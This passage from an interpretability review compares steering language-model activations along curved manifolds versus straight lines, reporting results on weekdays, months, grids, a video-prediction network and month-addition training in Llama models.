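A more serious problem with the comparison is that linear steering replaced all 4,096 numbers in the prompt's activation with a point between two averages, while steering along the spline changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest. Linear steering may have scored worse partly because it erased whatever the prompt's activation contained outside those components.

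Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, reran the four tasks with both methods restricted to 64 components. The advantage of the spline disappeared. (Their scores are on a different scale from those above, so only the comparisons within each column are meaningful.)

| Method | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 64 components | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
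| Spline, 64 components | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Learned path, whole activation | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

For weekdays, this could be because neither method reliably steered the model to the target day, which was the most probable token at the end of only 29% of paths. The team used 21 paraphrases of each question, so more of the 64 components may describe wording instead of the day. But for months and ages, both methods made the target the most probable token every time, and the spline still scored slightly worse than the straight line.

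Part of the original result still holds. The spline passed through 95% of the intermediate ages and 82% of the intermediate months, so the outputs came mostly in order. It is unclear whether following the curve makes the outputs more natural. Running both paths with both kinds of replacement on the same prompts would settle this.

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, uses a formula that avoids the problem. An encoder e finds the position of activation x on a learned curve γ, and the method adds

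γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

to x, where α is the distance to move. Everything else in the activation stays as it was. If the curve is straight, the formula adds the same vector to every activation, which is ordinary linear steering, so the two versions differ only in the path.

*PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers language models between personas, uses the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance to predict when a curved path will help. When the ratio is low, the two paths nearly coincide, so the choice between them should matter little. A high ratio is harder to interpret, because points with no structure can also produce one.

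### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, then searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line and adjusted ten control points, each with 32 principal components. If the model's outputs depend on the activation curve, the search should bend the line towards it.

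The paths found by the search partly followed the activation curve, and more closely than straight lines did. Their R² scores, where 1 is a perfect match, were 0.77 for weekdays (0.42 for straight lines), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24).

This is the most persuasive of the language-model results because the search didn't use the activation curve's location, but two choices still favoured a match. The score counts only directions in which the curve extends, so it ignores deviations in other directions. For every task except weekdays, the team also penalised activations whose length differed from that expected from the endpoints, to stop the search from taking a shortcut through very long vectors. That shortcut suggests that activations far from the curve can produce similar outputs.

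For a single weekday question, this is expected. The output has eight probabilities that add up to 1, so seven can vary freely, while the search can adjust 32 numbers at each control point. Many different activations should therefore give almost the same output. The search shows that the natural curve is one good route through these activations, but not that it is the only one.

### Grids, cylinders and a moving car

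Weekdays and ages have an order that the model could have learned in training. To test a structure it couldn't have seen, the team assigned unrelated nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, each one a neighbour of the last. Given enough of the walk, the model predicts words that are neighbours on the grid, and its activations form a surface with the same layout. The team repeated the test with a 9 × 9 cylinder.

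For both the grid and the cylinder, distances along the activation surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output surface, compared with 0.90 (grid) and 0.81 (cylinder) for straight-line distances. Steering along one direction of the grid changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged. This is stronger evidence of use than the weekday result because it shows that the model can respond to two coordinates separately. However, the researchers supplied the grid coordinates when they fitted the surface, whereas Isomap would have had to find them. Isomap also couldn't have flattened the surface without distortion, because the surface is shaped like part of a sphere.

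Weekdays also showed a second dimension in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. When the team grouped questions by the number of days added, from 1–5 up to 16–20, the centroids formed a stack of circles resembling a curved cylinder. Steering around one of the first three circles kept the days in order, but answers were less certain in the groups that added more days. Averaging over all questions with the same answer, as in the main experiment, merges these circles into one.

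The last test used a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The network doesn't output the car's position, so the team calculated "output" probabilities from how close each activation was to the average activation for each position. Both curves therefore came from the same activations, and the match between them isn't independent evidence.

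The decoded images test whether the model uses the recovered geometry. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars before a sudden jump to the destination. Labels also help in this example, because the activations for the wall at one end of the track lie close to those for the goal at the other, and a neighbourhood graph built without labels could easily join them and turn the track into a ring.

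### Steering without labels

Oozeer and colleagues wanted to steer the model without labelling each prompt or choosing the shape of the curve. They trained an encoder, a small network that turns each activation into a short code, so that the straight-line distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. They then looked for the path between two activations that is shortest when distance is measured between codes. Calculating the output distances still requires a list of the possible answers, such as the seven weekdays.

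The learned path gave much more natural outputs for weekdays and months, but less natural ones for letters and ages. It also put more probability on the target, for example 0.79 compared with 0.14 for ages. Geometry can't explain this higher probability, because every path ends at the target's centroid. The probability there depends on how much of the activation a method replaces, and the learned-path method replaces all of it.

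The same doubt applies to the naturalness scores, because the team didn't test a straight line that replaces the whole activation. For weekdays, they checked the encoder against an exact calculation of how the outputs respond to each change in the activation. The paths found with the two methods differed by 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The encoder may be very accurate, or both searches may have stayed close to the straight line they started from.

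Steering with encoders restricted to 64 components worked no better than steering along a straight line in any of the 15 versions for weekdays or the seven for months. Some of these encoders learned distances from random walks on a neighbourhood graph, which makes them the closest test so far of steering with a graph like Isomap's. Encoders trained on output distances failed in the same way with the same restriction, so these results aren't evidence against graph distances.

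Isomap could order the points without labels, and a spline through the ordered points would then give a path for steering. To test this with GPT-2 small's activations for years, one could fit the path using only even years, replace an activation with the point on it halfway between 1934 and 1936, and check whether the model's output matches its output for 1935. Unlike the weekday experiment, this would test a point that the curve wasn't forced to pass through.

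### Structure that is present but not sufficient

A model may use a different structure from the one that is easiest to see. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied month questions in Llama-3.1-8B, building on earlier work by Feucht and colleagues. Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds month numbers around layer 18 using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as it does in ordinary addition. For example, it computes 6 + 4 to find the month four months after June. The twelve-month loop in layer 28 is not one of these circles, so it may hold the answer without being used to compute it.

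The model answered only 36.3% of Todd and colleagues' 1,074 questions correctly, mostly because it failed when the sum was larger than 12. They trained a small set of extra weights to move the activations closer to ideal circles, without scoring the model's answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on correct answers. In a second task, breaking lines of text at a fixed width, training on an ideal helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.6.

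To test whether the sharper circles caused the improvement, the team copied them into the original model. Replacing only the parts of the original activations that lie in the trained circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%, and replacing a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain. So the circles were a good training target, but most of the improvement reached the output through other directions.

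This result shows that a clean Isomap curve can become sharper at the same time as the model improves, even when the improvement does not depend on it. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) examines a related gap in models given technical sketches by comparing what linear probes can decode from the activations with how the models answer matched multiple-choice questions.

Some published curves haven't been tested by intervention. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* fitted a manifold to Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it read short stories, and traced how the activations moved between emotions from sentence to sentence. It didn't change any activations, so it shows only that a story's mood can be decoded from them. To test whether the model uses the mood, researchers could move the activation after a sad sentence towards happiness and see whether the model continues the story more cheerfully.
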